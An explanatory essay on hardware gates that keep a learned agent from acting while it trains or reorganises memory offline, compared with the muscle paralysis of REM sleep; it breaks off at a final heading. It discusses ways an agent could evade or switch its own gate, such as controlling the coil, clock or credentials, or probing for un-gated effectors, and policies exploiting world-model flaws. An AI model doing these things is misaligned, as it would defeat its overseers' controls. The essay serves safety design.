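# Hardware gates that stop a learned agent from acting during unsupervised operation

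## What it means to switch off an agent's effectors

A learned agent is a machine or program that chooses its actions based on training, not hand-written rules. Many such agents compute when they have no task, replaying stored experience, practising on episodes they generate themselves or reorganising their memory. None of this requires contact with the world. A hardware gate enforces that separation from outside the agent by blocking its commands before they reach whatever carries them out. While the gate is closed, the agent can keep computing but cannot act. The muscle paralysis of dreaming sleep is a natural version of such a gate. Similar engineering tools include the interlock, which prevents an action unless a stated condition holds, and the sandbox, a restricted environment in which a program can reach only what its operator has allowed.

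A household robot might clear tables and load a dishwasher by day, then return to its dock at eleven in the evening and rest its arm. A timer that the robot's computer cannot access then puts the motor drives into safe torque off. SEW-Eurodrive's *STO* describes this as a state in which the drive no longer supplies the motor with power for generating torque. The computer stays on, and until morning the robot's control network practises on a learned model of the kitchen, which predicts the results of different movements. The network's commands should go only to the model. If a fault sends one to the real arm, the motors cannot carry it out because the timer has disabled their drives.

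The robot is invented, but both parts of the arrangement exist. In *Dream to Remember*, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to steer a large, frozen robot policy. They trained it inside a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action. Using only imagined episodes, this training improved performance on three tasks in sequence on a real Franka robot arm. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark, the same method raised average success from 63.7% to 74.8% over eight tasks in sequence. The other part is much older. *PR2 run stops*, a ROS Wiki tutorial last edited in 2010, describes the stop buttons of the PR2, a two-armed research robot. Pressing one disables the motors completely, but all the software keeps running, and the joint encoders keep counting if someone moves an arm by hand.

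Some kinds of learning cannot happen while an agent's effectors are off. When Tharwat and colleagues used an off-the-shelf world model that had not been trained on the target tasks, its predictions were too inaccurate to learn from. The steering network had to learn the new tasks by acting in the environment, and the world model served only to rehearse old ones. DayDreamer, a robot-learning system that the survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes, keeps collecting new experience with its latest policy while it trains, which it could not do with its motors off.

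How useful such a gate is depends on whether anyone can build one that the agent did not learn and cannot alter, how often it fails when it has to block a command, and what the agent can still bring about while the gate is closed.

### Effectors and gates

An effector is anything through which an agent changes the world. A robot's obvious effectors are its wheel motors, arm joints and gripper. A software agent, typically a language model that calls tools, acts through network connections, file writes and calls to other programs. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), a proposed design for isolating dangerous AI models, uses "port" for every channel that carries inputs to a model or outputs from it, whether the channel connects to a network, a disk or an industrial actuator. The design requires control over all the ports that the model can see. This is demanding, because a robot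 whose motors are all gated can still act through a live wireless card.

The gate is the mechanism that determines whether commands reach the effectors. A mode signal tells it whether the agent may act at present, and in the kitchen the timer supplies that signal. A closed gate lets nothing through. (Electricians use the word the other way round: a relay conducts when its contacts close, so a closed gate in the motor supply is a relay with open contacts.)

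A file write counts as an effector, but the gate has to allow some writes. The kitchen robot has to save what its network learned overnight, and an agent that tidies its notes has to save the tidied version. Blocking those writes would make the night's work pointless. The designer therefore has to distinguish stores that only the agent reads from stores that people and other programs also read. Whatever the agent writes to its own stores can still influence what it does once the gate opens.

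### Two senses of "unsupervised"

People use "unsupervised operation" to mean two things. They may mean that the system generates its own inputs, by imagining them or replaying them from storage, or that the agent's actions take effect before any person has reviewed them. Both are true in the kitchen at night, but either can occur without the other.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that goes through an agent's past sessions and memory stores, extracts patterns and rewrites the memory. The process runs on stored material, and a developer can either review the changes before they take effect or let them apply automatically. The announcement also describes how a developer can define a good outcome, leave the agent to run on a real task and receive a notification when it finishes. Here the inputs are live, and a separate automated grader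 assesses the output along the way, but no person needs to look at anything until the end.

Research systems also fall on both sides. In *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), a language model reasons about a stored context before any question about it arrives. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) proposes replacing the usual split between training and testing with alternating "wake" and "sleep" phases, in which the model takes in new information and then consolidates it internally. By contrast, Hello Robot's *Stretch 4 Safety Guide* requires an experienced researcher to monitor the company's mobile robot at all times, and notes that the robot is not certified for home use. A Stretch that trained on imagined episodes under those rules would generate its own inputs while under constant supervision.

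An agent working on imagined episodes needs a different gate from one carrying out a live task unsupervised. The first loses very little when all its effectors are switched off, but the second needs its effectors, so a complete block ends its task.

### Three tests for a gate outside the learned system

To lie outside the learned system, a gate must meet three conditions: training does not change it, the agent cannot rewrite it, and the agent's outputs do not switch it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) supports the second condition by arguing that a gate the agent can loosen, bypass or delete when it is inconvenient becomes one more thing for the agent to optimise. The third condition is needed because the agent's outputs could still switch a tamper-proof gate.

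| Mechanism | Does training change it? | Can the agent rewrite it? | Do the agent's outputs switch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Yes | Yes, if it can alter its own weights | Yes, the refusal is itself an output |
| Learned safety filter | Yes, if it keeps learning | Depends on where the filter runs | Yes, the proposed action determines the verdict |
| Permission check on the same machine | No | Only by gaining control of the operating system | No, if something else sets the mode |
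| Relay in the motor supply | No | No | Depends on what drives the coil |

A trained refusal is a tendency to decline certain actions, and it resides in the same network that chooses the actions. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) grant that such training improves typical behaviour, but object that it creates no boundary between decision and execution that the model cannot bypass, so nothing else stops the action when the model errs. Overnight training adds to the problem because it may alter the weights that hold the refusal.

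Chen and Nan (2026), in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, add a second learned module for safety downstream of a frozen task policy. Before each action, a critic network estimates the risk of collision. The module accepts a low-risk action, slightly corrects a moderately risky one, and switches to a recovery policy when the risk is high. The share of episodes with a collision fell from 70% to zero in a reaching task with a robot arm, but only from 65.3% to 41.3% in the larger of two mazes. The module is useful as a collision filter, but it is not a gate in the sense required here. The critic and the recovery policy keep learning from what the robot does in operation, and the module has no state in which it blocks every action, since any action the critic scores as harmless goes through.

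A permission check is ordinary code, so training the agent does not change it. *Governable AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, reserved access to a robot's actuator ports for one enforcement module. A process simulating a malicious AI tried to open the ports and received an error. According to the paper, it would have failed even with administrator rights. The experiment did not cover an agent that had altered the kernel. The trusted computing base of a protection is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for it to hold. When a check runs on the agent's own machine, that base includes a whole operating system.

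Moving the check to a program that the agent can reach only through requests reduces the problem. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) does this for a language model that runs a thin-film deposition machine. The machine's own control application holds the limits, so the agent's capability is, in the paper's words, "bounded by construction rather than by instruction". An interlock that stops an action from the operator's panel also stops the same request from the agent.

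A relay has no weights to train or code to rewrite, but its coil is a weak point. If the robot's own computer supplies the coil current, an agent with access to that output controls its own gate. Hello Robot's Stretch has a similar weakness, although its stop button, the run-stop, works in firmware rather than through a relay. When a user, olaghattas, asked on the company's forum how to operate the run-stop remotely, the reply named a software service that turns it on and off. Any other program with access to that service can also operate the run-stop. A relay in the kitchen robot passes all three tests only if a source beyond the agent's reach, such as a timer or a key switch, drives it.

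### Blocking, limiting and shutting down

"Stopping" an agent can mean blocking all its commands, limiting them to a permitted range, or shutting the whole system down. The isolation levels in the Guillotine design put the three side by side. At the level that Mickens and colleagues name "probation", the system restricts a model's inputs and outputs, which is limiting. At "severed" the model can use no port at all, but its processor cores stay powered so that supervisors can examine its memory, which is blocking. "Offline" cuts power to every core and disconnects the cables. (Two further levels destroy equipment.)

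Only blocking leaves the computation running with no effects outside, provided the model keeps access to its processors. Guillotine treats graphics processors, the chips that do most of a large model's arithmetic, as devices behind ports, so a severed model would lose them along with the network. That is acceptable for inspection, the design's purpose, but a gate for overnight training would have to leave those chips connected and cut everything else.

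In practice, limiting an agent's actions is far more common than switching off its effectors. *ROSClaw* (2026), a framework that lets language-model agents operate robots, checks each proposed call against speed bounds and a list of permitted interfaces, and returns rejected calls to the agent so that it can plan again. An independent emergency stop halts the robot whatever the agent does. Stretch's firmware caps motor torque, and the robot restricts fast driving while its lift is high so that it is less likely to topple. These limits reduce harm during live work, but they do not stop the agent from acting, and a harmful action may lie well inside the permitted range. Kim and colleagues cite the rule that a soft toy must not go on a hot stove. An arm can break this rule however slowly and gently it moves.

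Shutdown stops the agent from acting by stopping its processing, so the kitchen robot would learn nothing overnight. Shutdown can also be difficult, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), because a system may be spread over many machines or may be in the middle of a critical task, such as driving, that another system has to take over.

### Fail-safe design and the cost of a false closure

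The *fail-safe* entry (2015) in Electropedia, the international vocabulary of electrical engineering, defines the term as "capable of preserving safety in the case of failure" and notes that the safe conditions need defining for each application. A docked robot is safe when it is still, so a fail-safe gate leaves its effectors off when power or signal is lost. A relay is an inexpensive way to do this. Current through its coil holds the contacts together, and a spring pulls them apart if a wire is cut, the battery runs flat or the timer dies. By contrast, Hello Robot says that its Stretch robot starts up with motion enabled, that someone has to tap the run-stop to disable it, and that the function carries no safety guarantee.

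Guillotine applies the fail-safe principle to a data centre. The administrators' console and the processor cores that supervise the model exchange a periodic signal, and if either side stops receiving it, the system goes offline. The supervising software can tighten the isolation but never relax it. Three of the seven administrators must agree to tighten it, and five must agree to relax it.

Designers need to plan for the return of power as carefully as for its loss. ABB warns in a drive manual that a drive cannot detect changes in its safe-torque-off circuit while its control unit has no power. If the circuit permits motion and a start signal is active when power returns, the motor may start without a new command.

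However, staying still is not always safe. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *fail safe* as a failure mode that prevents damage but may let security lapse, and *fail secure* as one that keeps the system secure but may cause damage. For a docked robot the two coincide, but they differ when the robot is holding up a load or its own body. RPTU's *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, a German university project, points out that a humanoid whose joints suddenly lock will topple uncontrollably, which may be more dangerous than whatever triggered the stop. A safety standard for robots that must actively balance is still a committee draft at ISO, the international standards body. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots that run on AI models, warns that a robot can also drop its load if a brake engages unexpectedly at speed or a joint lock releases under a heavy payload.

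Some manufacturers therefore leave selected effectors on. Opentrons' *E-stop* explains that when someone presses the emergency stop on the Flex, a laboratory robot, brakes hold the vertical axes and the gripper's jaw motors stay powered so that the robot does not drop the labware it is holding. A gate that closes on a schedule avoids much of this trouble because the robot can first put down its load and settle into a stable position. False closures during the working day cause the most trouble.

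Those false closures also give owners a reason to weaken the gate. The owner of an earlier Stretch, nwright, reported that pressing the stop button sometimes let the robot's wrist go limp and fall onto its laser distance sensor. The solution given on the forum was to edit a parameter file so that the run-stop no longer applied to that joint. The edit protects the sensor, but it leaves a file on the robot's computer to determine which joints the stop button disables.

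## How the sleeping brain blocks movement during dreams

Vivid dreams come mostly in rapid eye movement (REM) sleep. During this phase the electrical activity of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, looks much as it does in waking, but the muscles that hold up the body go slack (atonia). The brain is then an active controller with most of its effectors off. Jouvet (1965), who called this phase "paradoxical sleep", reported that in cats an episode lasts six minutes on average and that such episodes fill about 15% of the day.

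### From the brainstem to the muscles

The pathway starts in the sublaterodorsal nucleus, a small cluster of cells in the pons, the middle part of the brainstem. In humans, this nucleus is usually called the subcoeruleus. Most of its cells that become active in REM sleep release glutamate, a transmitter that excites other neurons. According to the review *REM Sleep at its Core*, drugs that activate these cells can cause atonia, and damage to the nucleus can prevent it.

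Fibres run from the pons down to the ventromedial medulla, at the lower end of the brainstem. There they excite cells that send their own fibres down the spinal cord to the motor neurons, whose signals make muscles contract. These cells release the inhibitory transmitters glycine and GABA, which push a motor neuron's voltage away from its firing threshold. Commands from higher in the brain can still reach the motor neuron, but it is much less likely to pass them on.

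Valencia Garcia, Brischoux and colleagues (2018), in *Ventromedial medulla inhibitory neuron inactivation induces REM sleep without atonia*, tested the medulla's role by disabling its inhibitory neurons. They injected seven rats with a virus that suppresses a protein neurons need to release GABA and glycine, and gave five others a control virus. A month later, the treated rats moved violently during REM sleep, without the muscle paralysis (atonia) that normally keeps the body still. They spent about as long awake and in slow-wave sleep as the controls. Their REM episodes were somewhat shorter (1.3 minutes versus 1.6), probably because the movements kept waking them.

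Researchers still disagree about whether the medulla alone paralyzes the muscles during REM sleep. Krenzer, Anaclet and colleagues (2011), in *Brainstem and Spinal Cord Circuitry Regulating REM Sleep and Muscle Atonia*, blocked transmitter release from selected cells in mice and concluded that inhibitory neurons within the spinal cord also contribute. Valencia Garcia and colleagues looked for such neurons in rats catching up on lost REM sleep and found active glycine cells in the medulla. Glycine cells in the spinal cord were active mainly in rats that had been walking on a treadmill. *Sleep medicine*, a 2022 review, includes both routes and treats them as redundant. If that is right, damage to one route would not necessarily end the paralysis completely, which might explain some of the conflicting lesion results.

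A separate group of cells controls when the block comes on. Neurons in the midbrain and upper pons inhibit the sublaterodorsal nucleus, and the nucleus inhibits them. *Parkinson's Disease and Sleep/Wake Disturbances* describes the pair as a flip-flop switch. The more active side silences the other, so the system tends to stay in one state and then change over quickly. In machine terms, this switch supplies the mode signal.

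### Which receptors hold the muscles still

Brooks and Peever (2012) tried to undo the last step with drugs. They recorded the electrical activity of the chewing muscles in sleeping rats and applied the drugs directly to the motor neurons that drive those muscles. Earlier work had suggested that the fast receptors for GABA and glycine, which open a channel in the cell as soon as the transmitter binds, caused the paralysis. But blocking these receptors did not end it, as the Society for Neuroscience's *Study Identifies How Muscles Are Paralyzed During Sleep* (2012) reports. Muscle tone returned only when the researchers also blocked GABA-B receptors, which act through a slower chain of signals inside the cell. *Rapid eye movement sleep behaviour disorder* lists the full combination of three drugs, one against each type of GABA receptor and one against the glycine receptor.

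The block seems to have a backup, since disabling the fast receptors alone does not lift it. However, *Revisiting Antagonist Effects in Hypoglossal Nucleus* argues from the same data that the drugs raised the general level of activity without removing whatever is specific to REM sleep. With all three drugs in place, jaw activity in REM sleep rose only to the level the rats had shown in non-REM sleep before treatment, and it still fell by about the same proportion when they entered REM sleep. This objection seems serious. The experiment shows that GABA-B receptors matter, but it provides little evidence that the three receptor types together account for the whole block. The jaw's motor neurons are also in the brainstem, so the result may not apply exactly to those in the spinal cord.

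### Muscles that stay active

Breathing continues during dreams because no mammal could stop its diaphragm for six minutes at a time. The eyes and the small muscles of the middle ear also keep moving, according to *REM Sleep Behavior Disorder (RBD) in Dementia with Lewy Bodies (DLB)*. The reason these muscles are exempt is less obvious. Perhaps there was little selection pressure to paralyze them, since turning an eye cannot move a sleeping animal from where it lies.

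*Brainstem Circuitry Regulating Phasic Activation of Trigeminal Motoneurons during REM Sleep* reports lesion experiments in rats indicating that separate circuits control the eyes, the jaw and the muscles of posture, so a block on one group need not extend to the others. The recordings also show that the block is incomplete. In healthy rats, the jaw is slack for most of REM sleep but contracts in short bursts. These twitches do not harm a sleeping rat, but a robot arm that twitched while its gate was closed would show that the gate was faulty.

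### Cats without the block, and cats without a cortex

In his best-known experiment, Jouvet removed the block in cats that could still sleep by destroying a small area in the upper, outer part of the pons on each side. One or two weeks later, the sleeping cats began to stand up and attack enemies that were not there, or watch an invisible object for a minute or two. Their third eyelids were often relaxed over narrowed pupils, as in sleep. All eight cats with the lesion behaved this way. Damage nearer the midline had no such effect, and the behaviour disappeared when a cat with a partial lesion recovered its atonia.

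Jouvet thought that the forebrain was "dreaming" and that the lesion had removed the inhibition that normally holds back its motor output. The dreaming is an inference from behaviour, since cats cannot report dreams. *Rapid eye movement sleep behavior disorder as a model of early neurodegeneration* notes that what an animal does depends on the location and extent of the damage, which would be odd if every lesion simply let the cat act out the same dream. *Sleep patterning and behaviour in cats with pontine lesions* (1994) describes much of the released movement as similar to an awake cat orienting towards something. It seems well established that the block holds back organised behaviour, but much less certain that the cats were acting out dreams in the human sense.

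A second set of experiments shows that the brainstem can produce and time the paralysis without the cortex. Jouvet (1965, *Paradoxical Sleep*) removed the cerebral hemispheres and the thalamus from about 20 cats, cut the brainstem in front of the pons and kept the animals alive in incubators, many of them for more than two months. At regular intervals the head dropped, the neck muscles lost all tone, the eyes flicked sideways and breathing became fast and irregular. Jouvet recorded more than 10,000 of these episodes, which lasted six minutes on average, compared with six minutes and twenty seconds in intact cats.

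### Commands that move nothing

In *The brain simulates actions and their consequences during REM sleep*, Senzai and Scanziani (2024) tested in mice whether the body goes slack simply because the sleeping brain stops sending commands. They recorded from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that issues commands to turn the head. In awake mice, 170 of the 350 neurons they sampled changed their firing around head turns.

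Senzai and Scanziani detected turns in motionless, sleeping mice using head-direction cells, neurons in the thalamus that work as an internal compass, each firing most when the head points a particular way. The compass keeps shifting in REM sleep while the head is still. The researchers trained a decoder on awake mice, whose true heading a camera recorded, and then used it to read the "virtual" heading of sleeping mice. Of 79 turn-related neurons in the colliculus, 61 changed their firing around virtual turns, and the neurons largely kept the same preferred direction as when the mice were awake.

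To test whether the commands caused the virtual turns, Senzai and Scanziani silenced the right colliculus with a nerve toxin. Each colliculus mainly drives turns towards the opposite side, so silencing the right one should leave more clockwise turns than counterclockwise ones. In the next REM sleep, the compass swung clockwise, sometimes through full circles. The sleeping brain therefore issues a command, the body does not carry it out, and the brain updates its sense of direction as if it had. How the command reaches the compass is still unknown. The results come from a small number of mice and appeared as a preprint, but the silencing experiment supports the causal claim more strongly than recordings alone could.

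The eyes are exempt from this block, so their movements reveal some of the brain's activity during sleep. An earlier paper, *A cognitive process occurring during sleep revealed by rapid eye movements* (Senzai and Scanziani, 2022), found that the direction and size of a sleeping mouse's eye movements match those of its virtual turns. An agent's effector can therefore leak information about its internal activity even if the effector is too weak to do damage.

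### When the gate stays open, and when it stays closed

In people with REM sleep behaviour disorder, the block fails and they act out their dreams. *The Persistent Paradox of Rapid Eye Movement Sleep (REMS)* warns that this can endanger both the sleeper and anyone sharing the bed. The cause is often the slow death of the cells involved. *Neurophysiological Aspects of REM Sleep Behavior Disorder (RBD)* reviews post-mortem studies that found lost neurons and abnormal protein deposits in the regions that produce atonia. For many patients, the disorder is an early sign of wider disease. Valencia Garcia and colleagues estimate that about 80% of people whose disorder has no known cause later develop Parkinson's disease or a related condition, typically 10 to 15 years after the first symptoms. Antidepressants can also bring on the disorder, so a drug taken for another purpose can weaken the block.

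In sleep paralysis, the opposite failure, the person wakes, usually from REM sleep, but the atonia persists. They cannot move or speak, often feel pressure on the chest and may still see or hear parts of a dream. An episode lasts minutes and ends without treatment. Lack of sleep and irregular hours make episodes more likely. *Awake or Sleeping?* describes an account in which brain activity and muscle tone, which normally change together, change at different times. Cataplexy, a symptom of narcolepsy, appears to use the same circuit, but the paralysis begins when the person is already awake.

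The two disorders show that dreaming and paralysis are separate processes. They usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. An engineer who copies dreaming, as in Anthropic's "dreaming", does not also get the paralysis.

### How far the comparison with machines goes

REM atonia does fairly well on two of the three tests for a gate outside the learned system. Jouvet's cats kept it with no cortex, so it does not depend on anything the cortex has learned. And the sleeper cannot simply override it: someone in sleep paralysis is awake and badly wants to move, and the muscles stay slack. (The head-turn commands in mice come from the midbrain, so "outside the cortex" is not quite the right description of the block's position. It acts on the motor neurons, downstream of cortex and midbrain alike.)

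The case is weaker on the third test, whether the agent's own outputs can switch the gate. According to the review of early neurodegeneration, the atonia network has two-way connections with the basal ganglia and the limbic system, which deal with motivation and emotion. The organism that the gate restrains also controls when it closes. Jouvet found this timing very hard to override from outside. He used a shock to wake cats without a forebrain each time their neck muscles went slack. At first the episodes came every 40 to 45 minutes, as usual. After some hours a new one began within a minute of the last shock, and a nine-hour session could contain 155 episodes. Intact cats that he kept from REM sleep for more than a week sometimes fell into it straight from waking. The kitchen robot's timer closes its gate at eleven whatever state the robot is in, and a gate that followed the robot's internal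 need for processing would be less predictable.

The biological gate is also not a separate part that an engineer could isolate. *Relationships between phenomena of paradoxical sleep and their counterparts in wakefulness* (1979) reports that cats with pontine lesions also explored 23 to 127% more when awake. It suggests that atonia is an extreme form of an inhibition that also dampens responses during waking.

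The gate also fails by allowing movement, which a designer of docked robots would try to avoid. Paralysis requires cells to keep releasing inhibitory transmitters, so when those cells die, the muscles respond to the brain's commands again. A fail-safe relay would block movement when it failed. The biological arrangement is probably better for an animal, since a cat that stayed paralysed after an injury would starve.

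The last difference is that a learned agent might probe its gate for gaps. Atonia evolved to block the commands a brain issues in the course of dreaming, and nothing suggests that a dreaming brain tests which muscles still respond or remembers the next night that the eyes do. An agent gated every night might test its effectors and remember which ones respond if its training rewarded the results. It would have gaps to find if the gate, like atonia, exempted some effectors and let occasional twitches through.

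## How AI systems process without acting, and what sets the mode

A dreaming brain issues real motor commands, so it needs a block between those commands and the muscles. Many AI systems that compute offline have no such block and don't need one, because nobody has connected the offline process to an effector. Others compute offline with live motors or a working email account within reach. Whether a gate is useful therefore depends on the kind of processing.

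### Training inside a world model

In imagination training, an agent practises on a world model's predictions instead of in the world itself. The idea goes back to 1990. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used it successfully on a scene from the video game Doom in which the player has to survive monsters' fireballs. They recorded 10,000 rounds of random play in the real game. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next frame's numbers, and whether the player would die, from the current numbers and the player's action. The controller that chose the actions had only 1,088 parameters and trained entirely on these predictions. In the real game, it survived for an average of 1,092 time steps, above the 750 that count as solving the task.

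Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, applied the method to Minecraft on a much larger scale. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never touched the game during training. The world model first learns to predict the recordings, and the policy, the part that chooses actions, learns to imitate the players. The imagination phase then repeats a loop:

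1. The program picks a stretch of recorded play as a starting point.
2. The policy chooses a mouse and keyboard action.
3. The world model predicts the next frame in compressed form, and the policy chooses again, until the imagined episode is long enough.
4. A reward network scores each imagined step, and a value network estimates the reward still to come.
5. Actions that led to more than the value network had estimated become more likely, and the others become less likely. A penalty keeps the policy from straying too far from human play.

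For step 5, the program works backwards through the episode and calculates a return for each time step *t*:

R(t) = r(t) + γ · c(t) · [(1 − λ) · v(t) + λ · R(t+1)]

Here *r* is the predicted reward, *v* is the estimated value, and *c* is zero once the episode has ended. The number λ sets how much the calculation relies on the rest of the imagined episode instead of the value estimate. The discount γ is 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts about 5% as much as an immediate one. Both *r* and *v* come from networks, so the calculation requires no measurements from the game.

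Hafner and colleagues then tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of them and found a diamond in 0.7%. The diamond rate is low, given that experienced players find one in about 20 minutes, but no earlier agent had found one after training only on recordings. One reason they give for training from recordings is that running a partly trained agent on a physical robot is often unsafe.

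Robots now also learn by practicing in a learned simulator. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes the common aim as replacing expensive physical interaction. In *WoVR+*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a policy 120 times per task on real robot arms and trained a world model on the results. They then froze the model and updated the policy 50 times inside it without collecting any more robot data. Average success over six tasks rose from 39.2% to 55.8%, with 20 trials per task. The arms could have been powered off during all 50 updates without changing the result.

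None of these training loops uses an effector, but the policy produces the same commands it would use to act. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a companion paper on the Doom experiment, points out that the virtual and real games have the same interface, which makes it easy to move the controller from one to the other. The policy in WoVR+ produces joint and gripper positions, the same commands that move the real arms. A command sent to a real arm by mistake would therefore move it, which is the best reason to gate a robot that trains in imagination.

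### Why the gate has to open again

A policy trained in a world model can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. In early runs of the Doom experiment, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from ever shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed. These movements don't work in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the agent as optimising against "the quirks of a neural network".

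Ha and Schmidhuber measured the problem by changing how much randomness the model added to its predictions. With very little randomness, the controller survived for 2,086 of 2,100 steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than random play. With much more, it survived for 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game. A less predictable model is harder to exploit, but too much randomness made it too difficult to learn from.

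Newer models are far more accurate. People who played inside Dreamer 4's world model completed 14 of 16 Minecraft tasks, compared with five in the best earlier model. In WoVR+, success rates in the model and on the real robot correlated at 0.97 across six combinations of task and policy. Long predictions still drift, however. Packing a phone into a box, one of the WoVR+ tasks, takes four stages and about 700 control steps. When the model predicted everything from the first step, objects moved or disappeared and the later stages looked more successful than they were. Zhou and colleagues therefore started imagined episodes from recorded images of each stage and trained the policy on all four stages equally often. Success on the whole task rose from 30% to 75%. When they trained the policy on each stage only as often as it normally reached that stage, success fell to 20%, so the recorded starting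 points were not enough on their own.

*WorldSample* (2026) warns that heavy reliance on imagined episodes opens a gap between generated scenes and real interaction. To narrow the gap, WoVR, the forerunner of WoVR+, runs the improved policy on the real robot for a limited number of episodes, retrains the world model on them, and then freezes the model again. A hardware gate would have to let the robot act during those episodes, but it could block action during each round of training.

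The program in *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) trained on imagined episodes of 16 steps in one thread while another thread kept controlling the robot. A four-legged robot started on its back, with no simulator and no prior training. It rolled over within five minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and walked after roughly an hour. Because imagining and acting ran at the same time, a gate that blocked movement whenever the robot was imagining would have kept it from ever walking. When the researchers began knocking it over with a pole, it took ten minutes to learn to withstand a light push or get back on its feet after a hard one. A filter that removed high-frequency motor commands protected the robot, as did a person who stepped in when it reached the end of the training area.

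### Memory work in language agents

Language agents usually keep their weights fixed during offline work and rewrite text that later runs will read. In *Sleep-time Compute*, the model reasons in advance to produce a new version of the stored context, and answering from that version takes less computation.

In one of the test problems, Alice and Bob take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last token wins. The question, which comes later, is how many stack sizes up to 2,024 let Bob force a win. It follows from the rules alone that he can do so whenever the number of tokens leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5. Once the question arrives, only the counting is left, and the answer is 809.

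On two sets of maths problems, this preparation cut the computation needed at question time to about a fifth for the same accuracy. It helped less when the question was hard to predict from the context. When a lot of computation was available at question time, the ordinary method sometimes did slightly better.

The offline prompt in these experiments lists only two functions, one to rewrite a block of memory and another to finish. The agent that answers questions also has a function for sending messages to the user. The offline agent can't contact anyone if the software gives it only the functions in its prompt. The limit on acting is less clear in the programming study, where the offline agent may explore the code repository before any question arrives. Reading a file changes nothing outside the agent, but many tools that read files by running commands can also write them.

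According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Dreams*, each job run by the "dreaming" feature reads one memory store and between one and 100 past sessions, then writes a separate store with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced. The original store is unchanged, so a developer can discard the new one. A job takes from minutes to a few hours, and if it fails partway, the unfinished store remains for inspection.

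The new store has no effect until it is attached to a later session, either by a person or, with Anthropic's automatic updates, presumably by a program. Developers can watch what a dream reads and writes while it runs, which helps them find mistakes but doesn't show what else the job could have reached. The documentation describes no effector apart from the output store, and customers have to trust that there are no others.

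### Shadow mode in driving

A driving system in shadow mode runs in a moving car without controlling it. It receives live camera images and computes steering and braking commands while a person, or an older version of the software, drives. The car records the commands, and engineers compare them with what the driver did. As in imagination training, the commands are not carried out, but the inputs come from the road rather than from the system itself.

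The driver is still using the steering and brakes, however, so the gate can't cut their power. It has to sit between the shadow system and the actuators without interrupting the driver's own connection. If the shadow system runs on the same computer as the system controlling the car, the gate may be just a line of software that selects which commands to pass on. A separate computer with no wire to the actuators would be much easier to trust.

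Shadow mode also can't show where the system's own commands would have led. Suppose the system would have braked 50 metres before a junction and the driver brakes at 30. From the 50-metre point on, the cameras record the driver's approach, so a mistake that would have grown over several seconds shows up as a brief disagreement. A world model could simulate the system's course further, but it might predict the road wrongly.

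### What sets the mode

Existing schedules for offline work don't supply a mode signal. According to *Why AI Agents Are Starting to Dream* (Huang, 2026), Xiaomi's coding agent MiMo Code starts a memory job every seven days and gives it to an independent agent. In Huang's account, this schedule switches nothing off. In a gated agent, the signal that starts the offline work would also have to close the gate, preferably before the work begins.

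A timer is the simplest source for that signal, and it needs no information from the agent that the agent could falsify. But it will close the gate even if the kitchen robot is holding a tray of glasses. The timer also needs its own clock. If it takes the time from the robot's computer, an agent that controls that computer's clock can control when the gate opens and closes.

A physical key switch leaves the decision to a person. A robot with an arm might turn a key left in the lock, so the person should take the key away. The bigger danger is probably that someone who has to turn the key every evening will eventually forget, or will leave it in the "run" position to save a walk in the morning.

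An external scheduler is a program on another machine that changes the mode when certain conditions hold, for example when no tasks are waiting and the arm is parked. This avoids the problem with the tray, but the agent might influence each condition. Huang suggests that memory work could start when an agent's context, the text it can take into account at once, is nearly full. The context fills partly with what the agent writes, so the agent could hasten or delay the change by writing more or less.

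The end of the offline phase needs more care than the beginning. In *Sleep-time Compute*, the offline agent calls a function when it has finished reorganising its memory. This is reasonable for a memory job, but if the same call opened a gate, the agent would decide when it could act again. Credentials can create a similar problem. A developer starts one of Anthropic's dreams with an ordinary request to the company's servers, so an agent with the credentials for such requests may be able to start or cancel its own offline phases.

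The remaining option is to let a learned controller choose the mode. The nearest example is *Modelling the Control of Offline Processing with Reinforcement Learning* (Spens, Burgess and Behrens, 2025). It describes a controller trained to manage the offline learning of a second agent, which had to find its way through a small maze whose walls kept changing. In each "sleep" phase, the controller took three actions. It could update a world model from stored memories, train the maze agent on the memories themselves, or train it on episodes that the world model generated. The controller's reward was the maze agent's performance in the next "wake" phase.

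The controller learned to update the model first and then generate episodes. The maze agent reached its goal in 82% of trials, compared with 16% when it trained only on memories. In a second task, sorting pictures of clothing, real images worked better when each wake phase had included all ten kinds, and generated images worked better when it had included only two.

But this controller decided only what to do while asleep. Spens and colleagues fixed when the maze and clothing phases began and how many actions they contained, though in a third set of tasks chance could end a phase early. If the controller also chose when to sleep, it would learn whatever schedule raised its reward, such as staying awake an extra hour if that improved performance. Training would then change the mode signal, and the agent's outputs would switch the gate, however well built the relay was. Unlike a learned controller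 that sets its own mode, a timer, a key switch or an external scheduler can lie outside the learned system, if its designer protects the clock, the key or the credentials.

The controller could still be useful if it could only close the gate, a one-way limit like the one on the supervising software in the Guillotine design. It might close the gate early in the evening if the robot had a lot of new experience to process, but only the timer could open it in the morning. At worst, a faulty controller would close the gate too often.

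### Re-running a job that sent an email

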